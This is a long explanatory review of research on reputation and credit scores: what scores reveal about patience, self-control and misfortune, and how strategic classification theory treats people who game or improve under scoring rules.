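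The shared score hides who contributed, so its failure was no surprise. Individual scores didn't keep cooperation going either, although a model in *Stability of cooperation under image scoring in group interactions* (Nax, Perc and colleagues, 2015) had implied that they would. Duca and Nax argue that this is because players in a group can't punish one person without punishing the others. Suppose a player who has always contributed joins two players with a score of 1 and one with a score of 0. If she holds back to avoid rewarding the free rider, she also deprives the two contributors of money. Her own score then drops to 0, and her next group sees one more person who doesn't cooperate. Scores in this experiment also covered only the previous round, so a long record of contributing couldn't outweigh one lapse.

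Groups can do better when members can single out individuals. In another experiment that Milinski describes, groups of six alternated between a public goods game and a game in which they could help each other one at a time. Players who gave nothing to the pot got less help in the next round, and contributions stayed as high as they were at the start. When players learned that only public goods rounds remained, contributions collapsed. In *Cooperation in Groups of Different Sizes*, Wu, Balliet and colleagues (2020) told some online participants that others would see whether they had contributed and would then choose partners for a further task. This roughly doubled the odds of contributing, and it worked about as well in groups of 40 as in groups of four.

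People in a stable group may also be able to cooperate without choosing their partners. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), 120 people played a video game in groups of five. Players earned money by picking apples, which grew only if someone left the orchard to clean a river. They cleaned much more when each had a different color and everyone could see who had cleaned recently than when the others all looked alike. They mostly took turns cleaning. Duca and Nax's players could not have done this, because they met a new group every round.

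### Recovering from a low score

Trust rose in the transparent Munich groups even though nobody there could regain a lost point. Evidently, a score can encourage good behavior overall without letting people regain points, as long as most people never lose any. For those who do, the chance to recover matters a great deal. Genevsky recommends that scoring systems give people a real way to repair a low score, but a higher score may not be enough if others still distrust them.

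*A Negative Reputation Reduces Trust Despite Trustworthy Behavior* (Stenzel, Weiß and Hein, 2025) describes an experiment on what happens when experience contradicts a score. The 54 participants played 20 rounds of a trust game with each of several partners, whose choices the researchers had set in advance. Before the first round, participants saw a score that was supposed to show how cooperative the partner was. Some partners with bad scores cooperated 80 percent of the time, but participants still trusted them less than equally cooperative partners with good scores. Good scores did not have a similarly lasting effect, because participants lost trust in partners who had them but behaved badly.

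People may also restore someone's reputation only one step at a time. In *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity* (Yamamoto, Okada and Suzuki, 2025), participants judged characters who helped or refused to help someone in short scenarios. A character with a bad reputation who helped was judged neutral, and would presumably need to help again to be judged good. Refusing to help usually damaged a character's reputation, but not when the person refused had a bad reputation.

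If people judged others this way outside such scenarios, they could turn away low scorers without hurting their own reputations. In an experiment Milinski reports, however, his team planted a player in each group who never helped anyone, and people who refused to help that player got less help themselves afterwards. Designers of formal scores have to decide how to count such refusals. Duca and Nax's individual score counted every refusal against the player, which helped to lower everyone's scores. The Munich experiment scored only what receivers returned, so senders could refuse low scorers without losing points, and they did so freely.

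The Munich score also had an advantage over many real scores, because it recorded how fairly people had returned money and others used it only to decide whether to send them money. A credit score has the same advantage when a lender uses it. For a landlord or an employer, it may be closer to one of Genevsky's random grades, unless people who pay their debts on time also tend to behave better in other parts of life.

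## How much a credit score says about character

People with higher credit scores tend to do somewhat better on measures of patience and self-control. But these traits account for only a small part of the differences between people's scores, which are also affected by job loss, illness and upbringing.

### Patience

In *Impatience and Credit Behavior*, Meier and Sprenger (2007) tested whether impatient people have worse credit. They recruited 155 people at a Boston site that gives free tax help to people on low and moderate incomes. Each made 19 choices between $80 later and a smaller sum sooner, such as $75 today or $80 in a month. A raffle ticket determined which choice, if any, would be paid out, so people had a reason to answer honestly. Meier and Sprenger then obtained the participants' credit reports, with their permission.

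Their model separates two kinds of impatience. It assumes that $80 arriving in *n* months is worth this much to someone today:

$$80 \times \beta\,\delta^{n}$$

The factor δ shrinks the value of a sum a little for each month of waiting, and β shrinks it once more if the sum isn't immediate. Suppose a woman has a β of 0.9 and a δ of 0.95. To her, $80 in a month is worth 80 × 0.9 × 0.95, or $68.40, so she takes $75 today. If the choice is between $75 in six months and $80 in seven, β applies to both sums and makes no difference. Only δ matters for the extra month, which makes the $80 worth 80 × 0.95, or $76, against the $75, so she prefers to wait. She is fairly patient when both sums are in the future but takes the smaller one when she can have it now.

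People who gave little weight to the future (a low δ) had more overdue and defaulted debt and lower FICO scores. People who found it hard to resist a purchase (a low β) had bigger credit card balances, but their scores were not significantly lower. On this evidence, a low score is a better sign of little concern for the future than of trouble resisting purchases.

The relationship was weak. Among the 105 participants who had a FICO score and made consistent choices, patience alone accounted for 7 percent of the variation in scores. In a study of 437 people that Meier and Sprenger published later, the most patient scored about 30 points higher than the least patient, according to Columbia Business School's *Study Reveals an Association Between Impatience and Lower Credit Scores* (2011). That is a small gap on a 550-point scale.

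Bad credit may lead to impatience, if people in financial trouble choose the quick money because they need it. A brief shortage of cash is an unlikely explanation, because in the smaller study, participants' patience was not significantly related to how much they could still borrow, and it was still related to their scores a year later. But many people are short of money for much longer than a year.

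### Self-control

The most detailed evidence on personality comes from Dunedin, New Zealand, where researchers have followed 1,037 people since their birth in 1972 or 1973. For *Credit scores, cardiovascular disease risk, and human capital* (2014), Israel, Caspi and colleagues obtained credit scores for 860 of them at about age 38. The scores ranged from 12 to 961, with an average of 675. To measure participants' self-control, the researchers asked people who knew them how organized and persevering they were and how well they planned ahead.

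Self-control had a correlation of about 0.37 with the credit score, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, compared with 0.31 for household income, 0.28 for education and 0.24 for cognitive ability. Children in the lowest fifth for self-control grew up to have credit scores 103 points lower, on average, than children in the highest fifth. The childhood measure included impulsivity, so impulsivity may matter more than Meier and Sprenger's results suggest.

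Israel and colleagues also found that credit scores were related to health. They estimated each participant's "heart age" from cholesterol, blood pressure, diabetes and smoking, and a credit score 100 points lower was associated with a heart age about 13 months higher. Differences in self-control, education and cognitive ability accounted for about 45 percent of this correlation, compared with 15 percent for income and 6 percent for recent misfortunes. So a credit score carries some information about how people behave outside their finances. But few people would call education or cognitive ability a virtue.

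*Personality Traits and Financial Outcomes*, a 2023 paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, examined American cardholders. After accounting for income and demographics, it found that less conscientious people were more likely to carry card debt from month to month, but so were more agreeable people. Treating card debt as a sign of bad character would therefore penalize some people for being kind and cooperative. The paper did not examine credit scores or missed payments, and carrying a balance is not the same as failing to repay.

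### What a correlation of 0.37 leaves out

In the Dunedin study, the correlation between self-control and credit scores was 0.37. Squaring that gives the share of the variation in scores that self-control accounts for. It is about 14 percent, which leaves 86 percent unexplained.

An example with 100 people shows what this means for individuals. Suppose half of them have above-average self-control and half have above-average scores. If both measures follow a bell curve and their correlation is 0.37, the people will divide roughly like this:

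| | Below-average score | Above-average score |
|---|---|---|
| Below-average self-control | 31 | 19 |
| Above-average self-control | 19 | 31 |

A landlord who assumes that 50 people with below-average scores all lack self-control will be right about 31 of them. Tossing a coin for each person would get about 25 right. As with default rates, this advantage is more useful to a company with a million customers than to a landlord choosing one tenant.

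Knowing someone's self-control doesn't help much in guessing their score, either. Guessing the average for everyone in Dunedin would give a typical error of about 169 points. Taking self-control into account would reduce it to about 157.

Self-control, education, cognitive ability, income and recent misfortune together account for less than half of the variation in credit scores. Squaring and adding their correlations with the score gives about 43 percent, and the true total is probably lower because these things overlap. The rest of the variation could come from luck, traits that nobody measured, or the way the credit bureau calculates the score.

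### A reputation for patience

Economists have also built a hidden trait into models of lending. In *A Quantitative Theory of the Credit Score* (Chatterjee, Corbae and colleagues, 2023), the trait is patience, which lenders can't see. They watch what people do and use Bayes' rule to update their estimate of how patient each person is. In the model, a person's credit score is partly the market's current estimate of their patience.

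Suppose that half of 1,000 borrowers are patient and half are impatient, and that 2 percent of the patient borrowers and 8 percent of the impatient ones miss a payment in a given year. Then 10 patient borrowers and 40 impatient ones miss a payment, so a lender who sees a missed payment should raise the chance that the borrower is impatient from 50 to 80 percent. One missed payment can therefore be strong evidence of a trait, if the two types do behave this differently.

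In a 2020 version of their model, Chatterjee and colleagues estimated that the population divides into two groups of almost equal size whose patience differs by only 3 percent. People often move between the groups and tend to become more patient with age. A score in this model therefore estimates something that can change, whereas people usually think of character as lasting.

People in the model also repay partly to protect their reputation, so a good record can reflect the rewards for having one as well as the borrower's patience. If lenders could no longer track what individuals did, borrowers would have less reason to repay and interest rates would rise. Chatterjee and colleagues find that poor young adults of the less patient type would still benefit, because the more patient type would subsidize them. The model can't show how much of real default comes from impatience, because it assumes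 that patience is the hidden trait.

### Job loss, illness and divorce

Some of the best evidence on why people default comes from mortgages. During the Great Recession, falling house prices left one in four American mortgage borrowers "underwater", owing more than the home was worth. An underwater borrower may decide to stop paying even though they can afford the payments, which economists call strategic default. Earlier studies estimated that 30 to 70 percent of defaults were strategic.

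Ganong and Noel (2023), in *Why Do Borrowers Default on Mortgages?*, estimated that no more than 6 percent of defaults by underwater borrowers, who owe more than their homes are worth, were by choice. They linked mortgage records to bank accounts for 3.2 million borrowers and looked first at defaulters whose homes were worth more than they owed. These people had nothing to gain by defaulting, so Ganong and Noel assumed that something had gone wrong in their lives. Their income had dropped sharply in the months before they defaulted. If underwater borrowers were defaulting by choice, their income should have held up better, but it fell by almost as much.

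Ganong and Noel attribute 70 percent of defaults by underwater borrowers, who owe more than their homes are worth, to life events alone, such as losing a job. They attribute another 24 percent to a life event combined with being underwater. This is strong evidence that few people stop paying a mortgage simply because it suits them. The finding may not apply to credit cards, where a defaulter doesn't risk losing a home. Ganong and Noel also compared life events with house prices, not with personality. Someone who loses a job might avoid default with more savings, and how much people save depends on both their income and their patience.

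*Can't Pay or Won't Pay?*, which uses a long-running survey of American households, shows that misfortune alone doesn't explain why people default on their mortgages. Households whose head was unemployed were about three times as likely to default as those whose head had a job, and divorce and large medical bills also raised the risk. Yet among unemployed households with less than one month of mortgage payments in savings, more than 80 percent were up to date. Some of these people may have been unusually determined to pay and others may have had help from relatives, but their credit records would look equally good.

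Credit scores also reflect misfortune. Among the Dunedin participants, 222 had recently claimed sickness or unemployment benefits or had been living near Christchurch during the earthquakes of 2010 and 2011. Their scores were 97 points lower on average, a gap almost as large as that between the highest and lowest fifths for childhood self-control. *Does Consumer Credit Precede or Follow Health Among Older Adults?* reports that a decline in health can lower scores for up to three years, although low scores also came before poor health.

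Illness probably damages credit more in the United States than in New Zealand, which has universal health care. Israel and colleagues cite an estimate that ill health or a lack of health insurance caused 5 percent of New Zealand bankruptcies, and an older estimate that medical expenses caused more than 60 percent of American ones. The comparison is rough because the two estimates may not measure the same things.

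A low score may even result from a mistake. Herrine (2016), in *Credit Reporting's Vicious Cycles*, notes that critics of the American system complain of surprisingly high error rates and a poor process for disputing errors. A debt recorded by mistake is not evidence of the borrower's character, but someone who sees only the score can't detect the mistake.

Lenders have a practical reason to care about circumstances too. *Consumer credit scoring* (2004), by Avery, Calem and Canner, found that ignoring local economic conditions and events in borrowers' lives can make scoring models less effective. A borrower who missed payments during a temporary crisis may be more likely to repay than their credit record suggests.

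### Family and hometown

People also start adult life with very different chances of building a good record. *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) linked credit bureau and census data for more than 25 million Americans and found large gaps in credit scores by race, class and hometown. These gaps appear by age 25 and last throughout life. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Why do some people pay loans on time?*, the first missed payments are often on phone or utility bills rather than on mortgages, car loans or credit cards.

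Bakker and colleagues found that income and wealth accounted for at most 10 to 35 percent of the gaps in missed payments between groups. They also compared people who had moved between places as children, and estimated that childhood exposure to a place explains about half of the differences in repayment between hometowns. Growing up among people who tend to repay their debts improved a person's credit record, even if that person did not go on to earn more.

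If children learn from the people around them to pay bills promptly, it is harder to separate character from circumstances. The habit may well be a lasting trait by the time they are adults, but they didn't choose where they grew up. A landlord could therefore be right that an applicant has the habit and still be wrong to think the applicant is solely responsible for it.

### A moral appeal to late payers

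*Moral incentives in credit card debt repayment* (Bursztyn, Fiorin and colleagues, 2019) tested whether telling people that they ought to pay affects repayment. It should make no difference if repayment depends only on money and patience. The study followed customers of a large Islamic bank in Indonesia who had missed a credit card payment and had two days left before the bank would block their card and report them to the national credit registry. Being reported usually shuts people out of formal borrowing for at least two years. The bank sent randomly chosen customers different text messages.

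One moral message quoted the Prophet Muhammad: "non-repayment of debts by someone who is able to repay is an injustice." Without a message, 66 percent of customers missed the deadline. The moral message lowered that share by 4.4 percentage points. Neither a plain reminder nor a religious quotation unrelated to debt had a significant effect. Versions of the moral message without the religious references worked about as well.

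The bank also offered some customers a debt reduction worth half the minimum payment, which had at most 1.2 times the effect of the moral message. Warning customers that they would find it hard to get credit worked best, cutting the share who missed the deadline by 9.8 percentage points. So at least roughly ten in every hundred of these customers could have found the money but would have missed the deadline without the warning.

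Repayment is therefore partly a moral act. This partly supports the view that missed payments are a moral failing, since some late payers could have paid and didn't. But these people paid after one text message, which suggests they were more likely to have put the debt out of mind than to be indifferent to right and wrong. Most customers who got the moral message still missed the deadline, and the experiment can't show how many of them were unable to pay.

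The customers with the worst predicted credit risk also seem to have cared about the moral appeal. Among the riskiest tenth, 13 percent would normally have fallen more than 90 days behind, and the message cut this by 10.5 percentage points. An effect that large in a small group needs to be replicated, but it does not support the idea that high-risk borrowers are indifferent to their obligations.

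Most people think borrowers who can repay their debts should do so. Bursztyn and colleagues cite a survey by Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales in which 82 percent of respondents thought strategic default on a mortgage was morally wrong. Opinions differ more on how to treat people with low scores. Paine, Schoar and Thesmar (2025), in *Attitudes to Debt*, found that participants with more conservative moral values were more likely to support pricing loans by credit score, while more liberal participants thought it important to insure borrowers against bad luck.

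### Credit records and conduct at work

Employers who look for signs of character in a credit report often worry about theft, but studies disagree about whether bad credit goes with misconduct. Oppler, Lyons and colleagues (2008), in the *International Journal of Selection and Assessment*, reported that employees with a history of financial problems were more likely to engage in counterproductive behavior at work. Two other studies found no such link. In one, according to the Association for Psychological Science, Koppes Bryan and Palmer compared the credit reports of 178 employees of a large financial services company with their work records. Credit history was unrelated to performance ratings or citations for misconduct.

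Bernerth, Taylor and colleagues (2012), in *An Empirical Investigation of Dispositional Antecedents and Performance-Related Outcomes of Credit Scores*, collected credit scores, personality questionnaires and supervisors' ratings. The study covered about 200 people, according to an article reposted by the New Economy Project. Bernerth told Time that the scores were unrelated to deviant behavior at work. They correlated with how well people did their assigned tasks and with "citizenship behavior", such as helping colleagues without being asked.

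Bernerth's results suggest that a credit score may slightly help predict whether someone finishes work on time, which would fit the Dunedin finding on self-control. Herrine's conclusion that credit reports don't seem to give employers any useful information therefore seems too strong. But Koppes Bryan and Palmer found no link between credit and job performance, and neither their study nor Bernerth's supports the fear of theft.

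Both studies were small. With 178 people, researchers would fail to detect a true correlation of 0.1 about three times in four. Serious misconduct is also rare, and supervisors don't always discover it. So these two results don't rule out a link, and the finding by Oppler and colleagues is some evidence for one. But counterproductive behavior includes much more than theft, so an employer who rejects an applicant with bad credit for fear of theft is relying on weak evidence.

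### Reading one person's score

Someone who knows only that a person has a low credit score can reasonably infer that the person is more likely than average to miss future payments and somewhat more likely to be impatient or disorganized. The second inference is much weaker, and a small difference between two people's scores barely supports it. The average gap between Meier and Sprenger's most and least patient participants was about 30 points, and they mention credit counselors' estimate that six months of good habits can raise a FICO score by 20 to 50 points.

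A missed payment is even weaker evidence of a trait if the borrower is known to have had bad luck, because the bad luck already explains much of it. Suppose again that half of borrowers are patient and half are not, and that both kinds are equally likely to lose their jobs. After losing a job, 20 percent of the patient borrowers miss a payment and 30 percent of the impatient ones do. Of every 100 borrowers who lose their jobs, 10 patient people and 15 impatient people miss a payment. A borrower who missed one after losing a job is therefore 60 percent likely to be impatient, compared with 80 percent in the earlier example, where nothing was known about the borrower's circumstances.

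A low credit score doesn't justify concluding that someone is dishonest. Researchers have linked scores to patience, self-control and education, but an impatient person may never lie or steal. The score also doesn't show whether a particular person who missed a payment could have made it. A landlord who wants to know that has to find out what happened, and even a truthful account describes the person at the time of the missed payment, possibly years ago.

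## The theory of gaming and improvement under scoring

People can raise a score by improving or by gaming. Strategic classification is the mathematical study of decision rules whose subjects can, with effort or money, change the facts used to judge them. It derives what would happen if people responded to a rule in a certain way, but it doesn't measure how many borrowers actually respond that way.

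### A game between lender and borrower

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, start from the finding that children do better at school when their parents own more books. A school could therefore use the number of books at home to choose among applicants. But books are cheap, and parents who heard about the rule could fill an attic with unread books. The number would then predict very little. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good once people aim for it.

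Hardt and colleagues turn the problem into a game with two moves. The institution announces a rule. Each person then decides whether to change their features, meaning the facts that the rule takes into account. Someone with features *x* switches to whatever features *x′* make this as large as possible:

$$f(x') - c(x, x')$$

Here *f* is the value of the decision the person would get and *c* is the cost of the change. A rejected person makes a change if the cheapest route to acceptance costs less than acceptance is worth, and an accepted person changes nothing. The institution anticipates these responses and picks the rule that will be most accurate once they have happened. It wants to classify people correctly by their original features, so the model treats every change as gaming.

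Suppose a lender wants to approve everyone who starts with a score of 620 or more and nobody else. Approval is worth $500 to each applicant, and each extra point costs $10 in fees, interest or effort. Assume that applicants will raise their scores to the cut-off if doing so costs $500 or less, which means they will add up to 50 points. If the lender announces a cut-off of 620, it ends up approving people who started as low as 570, so it raises the cut-off to 670. An applicant who starts at 610 would now have to spend $600, which isn't worth it, while one who starts at 620 will spend $500 and be approved. The lender now approves exactly the people it wanted.

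The best rule is easy to work out here because there is only one score. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for some richer cases, but they prove that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard for costs in general, so no efficient method exists unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. They also tested their approach on spam from a Brazilian social network, using rough assumptions about spammers' costs of changing their messages. It beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and the assumed costs were wrong.

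### What qualified applicants pay

An applicant at 630 was already good enough for the lender, but with the cut-off at 670 must pay $400 for another 40 points to be treated as before. The higher cut-off protects the lender against applicants below 620, but qualified applicants between 620 and 670 bear the cost.

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this cost the social burden. They define it as the average, over everyone who is qualified (*y* = 1), of the least that a person must spend to be accepted:

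$$B(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{x' : f(x')=1} c(x,x') \;\middle|\; y=1\right]$$

If the lender has three qualified applicants, with scores of 630, 650 and 700, none of them pays anything at a cut-off of 620. At 645, the applicant with 630 pays $150, which makes the social burden $50. At 670, that applicant pays $400 and the one with 650 pays $200, so the burden rises to $200.

Milli and colleagues prove that, under fairly general assumptions about costs, an institution that faces gaming can't be more accurate than it would be with its ordinary cut-off unless it increases the social burden. Of all the cut-offs worth considering, the most accurate one imposes the largest burden. They think institutions should often choose a cut-off between the ordinary one and the most accurate one. After a natural disaster, for instance, the people who most need aid may find it very hard to improve their scores,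 but an aid organization with a small budget can't ignore false claims. In the lending example, a cut-off of 645 would spare qualified applicants most of the cost, but the lender would have to accept some borrowers who started between 595 and 620.

The trade-off depends on the assumption that people gain nothing from the change except a better score. If the applicant at 630 spent the $400 paying off debt and became a safer borrower, some of the burden would be an investment. Milli and colleagues accept that such a burden might be justified.

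### When points cost some people more

Raising a score costs some people more than others. Someone with savings can pay down a card at once, for example, while someone without them has to cut back on other things. Suppose a second group of applicants pays $20 per point, so $500 buys them only 25 points. With the cut-off at 670, they need a starting score of at least 645. Those between 620 and 645 are qualified, but approval would cost them more than it is worth.

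The lender could lower the cut-off to 645, which would be exactly right for the high-cost group. But then it would approve low-cost applicants whose scores started as low as 595.

| Cut-off | Lowest starting score that gets approved, at $10 a point | Lowest starting score that gets approved, at $20 a point |
|---|---|---|
| 645 | 595 | 620 |
| 660 | 610 | 635 |
| 670 | 620 | 645 |

Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, prove that this pattern is general. A sensible institution always picks a cut-off within the range, here from 645 to 670. Its only mistakes are to accept some unqualified people who can easily change their features and to reject some qualified people who can't. Separate cut-offs for each group would solve the problem, but institutions can rarely use them, especially when discrimination law protects the groups.

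A higher cut-off can also hurt one group more even when raising a score is equally hard for everyone. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. Creditworthy Black borrowers therefore had to gain more points to reach a high cut-off. In simulations, the gap in social burden widened each time the cut-off rose, and it widened faster when each point was also harder for Black borrowers to gain. The study used real scores and repayment records but relied on assumptions about how hard it is to raise a score.

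Accepting two groups at the same rate doesn't make the burden on them equal. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) tested this on the task of predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000, and assumed that changing a feature was twice as hard for African-American people as for white people. A classifier that selected the two groups at almost equal rates still placed a heavier burden on African-American people. One designed to equalize the burden nearly closed the gap.

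Hu and colleagues prove that subsidizing the disadvantaged group can leave both groups worse off. Suppose the lender, whose cut-off is 645, offers to pay half the cost of each point for the high-cost group. Each point now costs every applicant $10, so the lender can raise the cut-off to 670 and make no mistakes. A subsidized applicant at 630 used to buy 15 points for $300 and now has to buy 40 for $400. A low-cost applicant at 630 used to pay $150 and now also pays $400. No applicant benefits, but the lender does if the bad loans it avoids would have cost it more than the subsidy.

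The effect of a subsidy depends on what it pays for. *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) considers systems that can tell rejected people what to change to qualify, but sometimes strategically withhold this advice. Its subsidy lowers the cost of the recommended change but not the cost of manipulation. If large enough, such a subsidy narrows the gap between groups. A lender or government that wants to help borrowers who face higher costs would therefore do better to help them pay off debt than to help them raise their scores by any means.

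### When a rule leads people to improve

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, reject the assumption that all adaptation is gaming. In their main example, a student has limited time and a teacher sees only two marks, one for a test and one for homework. Suppose, for illustration, that an hour spent preparing to cheat on the test raises the test mark by 3, an hour spent copying answers raises the homework mark by 3, and an hour of studying raises both marks by 2.

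If only the test counts, the student does better by cheating. If the test and the homework count equally, an hour of studying earns 4 marks in total, while an hour of cheating on the test or copying homework earns 3. A student who wants a good total will study, because studying raises both marks at once, even though it isn't the quickest way to raise either one.

This doesn't always work. Suppose an hour of studying adds only 1 mark to each. The student could get the same marks from 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, and have 20 minutes left to earn more. The teacher then can't make studying worthwhile by changing the weights, or by using any other rule that rewards higher marks. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, in general, an institution can encourage an activity only if people can't replace it with something that takes less effort and produces features at least as good.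 When it can, a weighted sum of the features is enough.

Credit scores also add up points, so their form is less of an obstacle to encouraging improvement than the facts they use. If a score used card balances from many unannounced days instead of one monthly report, keeping the balance low all month might become the easiest way to raise the score.

A rule can also discourage people from doing things that are good for them. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, who worries about a child welfare risk score that takes into account a family's past use of public services. Families who fear a high score might avoid food stamps or public housing they need.

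### Knowing what causes what

The teacher knows that studying leads to learning, but institutions often don't know whether the features they reward lead to improvement. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019), Miller, Milli and Hardt imagine a software company that finds that good engineers contribute more to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to write. The company starts to favor applicants with many contributions, and applicants respond by contributing more. If contributing teaches them to program, they become better engineers, but if skilled engineers just happen to contribute more, the applicants only look better. The company's records could look the same in both cases.

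Miller and colleagues measure improvement by comparing people's average true quality before and after they respond to a rule. They prove that anyone with a general method for designing rules that produce improvement could use it to find out which features cause which. Designing such rules is therefore at least as hard as discovering causes, and records of who succeeded in the past are generally not enough to do it. Later methods, several of which *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) reviews, rely on assumptions about causes or on observing how people respond to different published rules.

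Rewarding only features that cause the desired outcome is neither necessary nor sufficient for getting people to improve. A test mark doesn't cause knowledge, yet rewarding it leads to learning if studying is easier than cheating. An institution has to know how hard each change would be for people as well as what it would cause.

The same uncertainty affects credit. High card balances might predict default because the payments strain a household's budget. If so, paying off the card makes the borrower safer. But the reason may instead be that people with unstable incomes borrow more, and then paying off the card once does little to reduce the risk. A lender who has only compared balances with defaults can't tell these explanations apart.

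A change that counts as gaming in this technical sense may be weak evidence of a person's character. Hardt and colleagues use the word for methods that are neither dishonest nor against the rules. Miller and colleagues point out that "gaming" usually means whatever the operator of the system dislikes, and cite an argument that people can have a legitimate interest in controlling how a rule classifies them. Someone whose credit score fell during an illness may look for the quickest way to raise it and still be honest.

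### Why higher stakes make a score less informative

If points cost everyone $10, the lender can avoid mistakes no matter how much approval is worth by raising the cut-off. When costs differ, the lender's mistakes depend on the value of approval. If approval becomes worth $1,000, low-cost applicants will buy up to 100 points and high-cost applicants up to 50. The right cut-off for the low-cost group rises to 720, which keeps out qualified high-cost applicants who start between 620 and 670. This range was half as wide when approval was worth $500.

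*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies this effect in general. In its model, each person has a natural action, what they would do if nobody were judging them, and a gaming ability, which determines how easily they can do more. As the stakes rise, people's actions reveal more about their gaming ability and less about their natural action. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (Qian and Yu, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about job applications when some applicants become much better than others at polishing them with AI.

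Frankel and Kartik also find that when more observers can see people's actions, those actions can become less informative to the observers who already saw them. This suggests that off-label use of credit scores could make lenders' own predictions worse. When landlords and insurers start to consult the scores, people have more to gain from a high one, and those who raise their scores the most may be the people who are best at raising scores.

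In a second paper, Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, ask what a decision-maker should do about this. They describe the data that a person produces as

$$x = \eta + m\beta\gamma$$

where η is the natural action, γ is the person's gaming ability and *m* is how easy the data are to manipulate. The remaining term, β, is how strongly the decision depends on the data. A larger β gives everyone more reason to game, which increases the part of *x* that comes from γ.

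In their numerical example, β would be 1 if nobody gamed. Once people respond, a lender who keeps re-estimating the model on new data might settle at 0.7, where the rule fits the data it produces. Frankel and Kartik prove that the lender can do better with a lower β, say 0.6. People then game less and the data become more informative, so a fresh analysis might support a β of 0.75. The lender has to avoid adopting that figure, because gaming would increase again. Competition may make this difficult, since a bank that used credit data less than its rivals did would be at a disadvantage. A regulator might therefore have to impose the lower β on all banks.

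A strict cut-off makes a decision depend very strongly on the data, since one point can be worth $500. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) instead considers rules that accept people with some probability. Suppose the lender raises the chance of approval steadily from zero at 590 to certainty at 650. Each point then increases the chance by one sixtieth, which is worth about $8.33, so nobody would pay $10 for it, and even low-cost applicants have no incentive to game. But the rule also rejects some qualified people by chance, which the lender would struggle to explain to them.

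### Secret and public rules

A lender could instead try to stop gaming by keeping the rule secret. Fair Isaac warned Congress in 2000 that people who knew its formula would game it, which fits this theory well. A feature like the number of books at home remains useful only while parents don't know that it matters. Hardt and colleagues prefer rules that still work when they are public, but they acknowledge that secrecy may sometimes be necessary for accuracy.

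But secrecy is hard to maintain. People can work out much about a rule by seeing whom it accepts, and they share what they learn. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to exchange tips on gaming Amazon's recommendations. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favors insiders who know how the system works. In effect, it makes points easier to gain for people with good information, and Hu and colleagues' results show that scoring benefits people who can gain points more easily.

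A secret rule can also hurt the institution that keeps it. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) studies an institution that keeps its rule secret but designs it as if people knew it, and finds that a small error in their guesses can greatly increase the institution's errors. In the lending example, suppose the lender secretly uses a cut-off of 670, expecting qualified applicants to climb to it, but everyone believes the cut-off is 660. An applicant at 630 pays $300 to reach 660 and is rejected. An applicant at 665 does nothing, thinking that score is high enough, and is also rejected. The ten-point misunderstanding leads the lender to reject every qualified applicant between 620 and 670.

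Secrecy also keeps people from improving, since they can't deliberately work on something they don't know about. The theory gives good reasons to disclose features that are hard to fake, or that make people more reliable when they change them. The case for secrecy is strongest for features that are easy to fake, but even then an institution may do better to give the feature little weight, because that still protects the score if the feature leaks.

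### People who misread the rule or copy others

People may misunderstand a scoring rule even when it is published. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, told participants in an experiment how much each feature counted and let them spend a limited budget on improving their features. People tended to underestimate the most important feature and overestimate the least important one. They made bigger mistakes when there were more features or the weights were very unequal. Some also spent too much of their budget on whichever feature started lowest.

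Ebrahimi and colleagues prove that such mistakes can hurt an institution, even if they make people worse at gaming its score. Qualified people may stop short of the cut-off, or not try at all, while unqualified people who overestimate how far they have to go may end up well above it. A lender that sets a cut-off of 670, assuming that everyone at 630 will know how to reach it, may reject many of the people it wants.

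*Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) is a more recent attempt to make the theory realistic about how people behave. In *Beyond Independent Manipulation*, Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) consider another way people might depart from the standard model. They suppose that people imitate someone similar who has already been accepted, instead of working out the best response to a rule themselves. In the lending example, imagine that applicants don't know the cut-off is 670, but each has a friend who got a loan with a score of 690. An applicant at 650 pays $400 to match the friend when $200 would have been enough. An applicant at 630 thinks approval would cost $600 and gives up, though $400 would have been enough.

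When people imitate others, each person's response depends on whom they know, which the original game leaves out. Lv and colleagues trained a classifier on simulated imitation, varying at random which accepted people each applicant could see. In their experiments, the classifier treated similar people more consistently than other methods did. But they assumed imitation rather than observing it, so their results can't show how common it is. Ebrahimi and colleagues' experiment is better evidence against the standard assumption, because real people saw the weights and still misjudged them.

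The theory's exact cut-offs are more vulnerable to these objections than its other conclusions. A lender can't safely raise its cut-off by 50 points just because a perfectly informed applicant would pay to raise their score by 50 points. The social burden is more robust because Milli and colleagues' definition doesn't depend on how people behave. It measures what a qualified person would have to spend to be accepted, whether or not the person knows the amount.

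### Finding out who is gaming

An institution that can't prevent gaming may still want to know who does it most. Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024) tried to find out in *Who's Gaming the System?*, using data from Medicare, the American public health insurance program that mainly serves older people. Private insurers that work with Medicare report their members' diagnoses, and the government pays them more for sicker members, using a public formula. Some insurers report extra diagnoses, an illegal practice called upcoding that costs taxpayers more than $12 billion a year.

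An insurer that reports a high rate of diagnoses may be cheating, or its members may really be sicker. In an example from Chang and colleagues, 5 percent of one insurer's members have a condition, but the insurer reports 10 percent. At a second insurer, 12 percent of members have the condition, and the insurer reports about 14 percent. An auditor who investigated the insurer with the higher reported rate would choose the second, although the first exaggerates much more.

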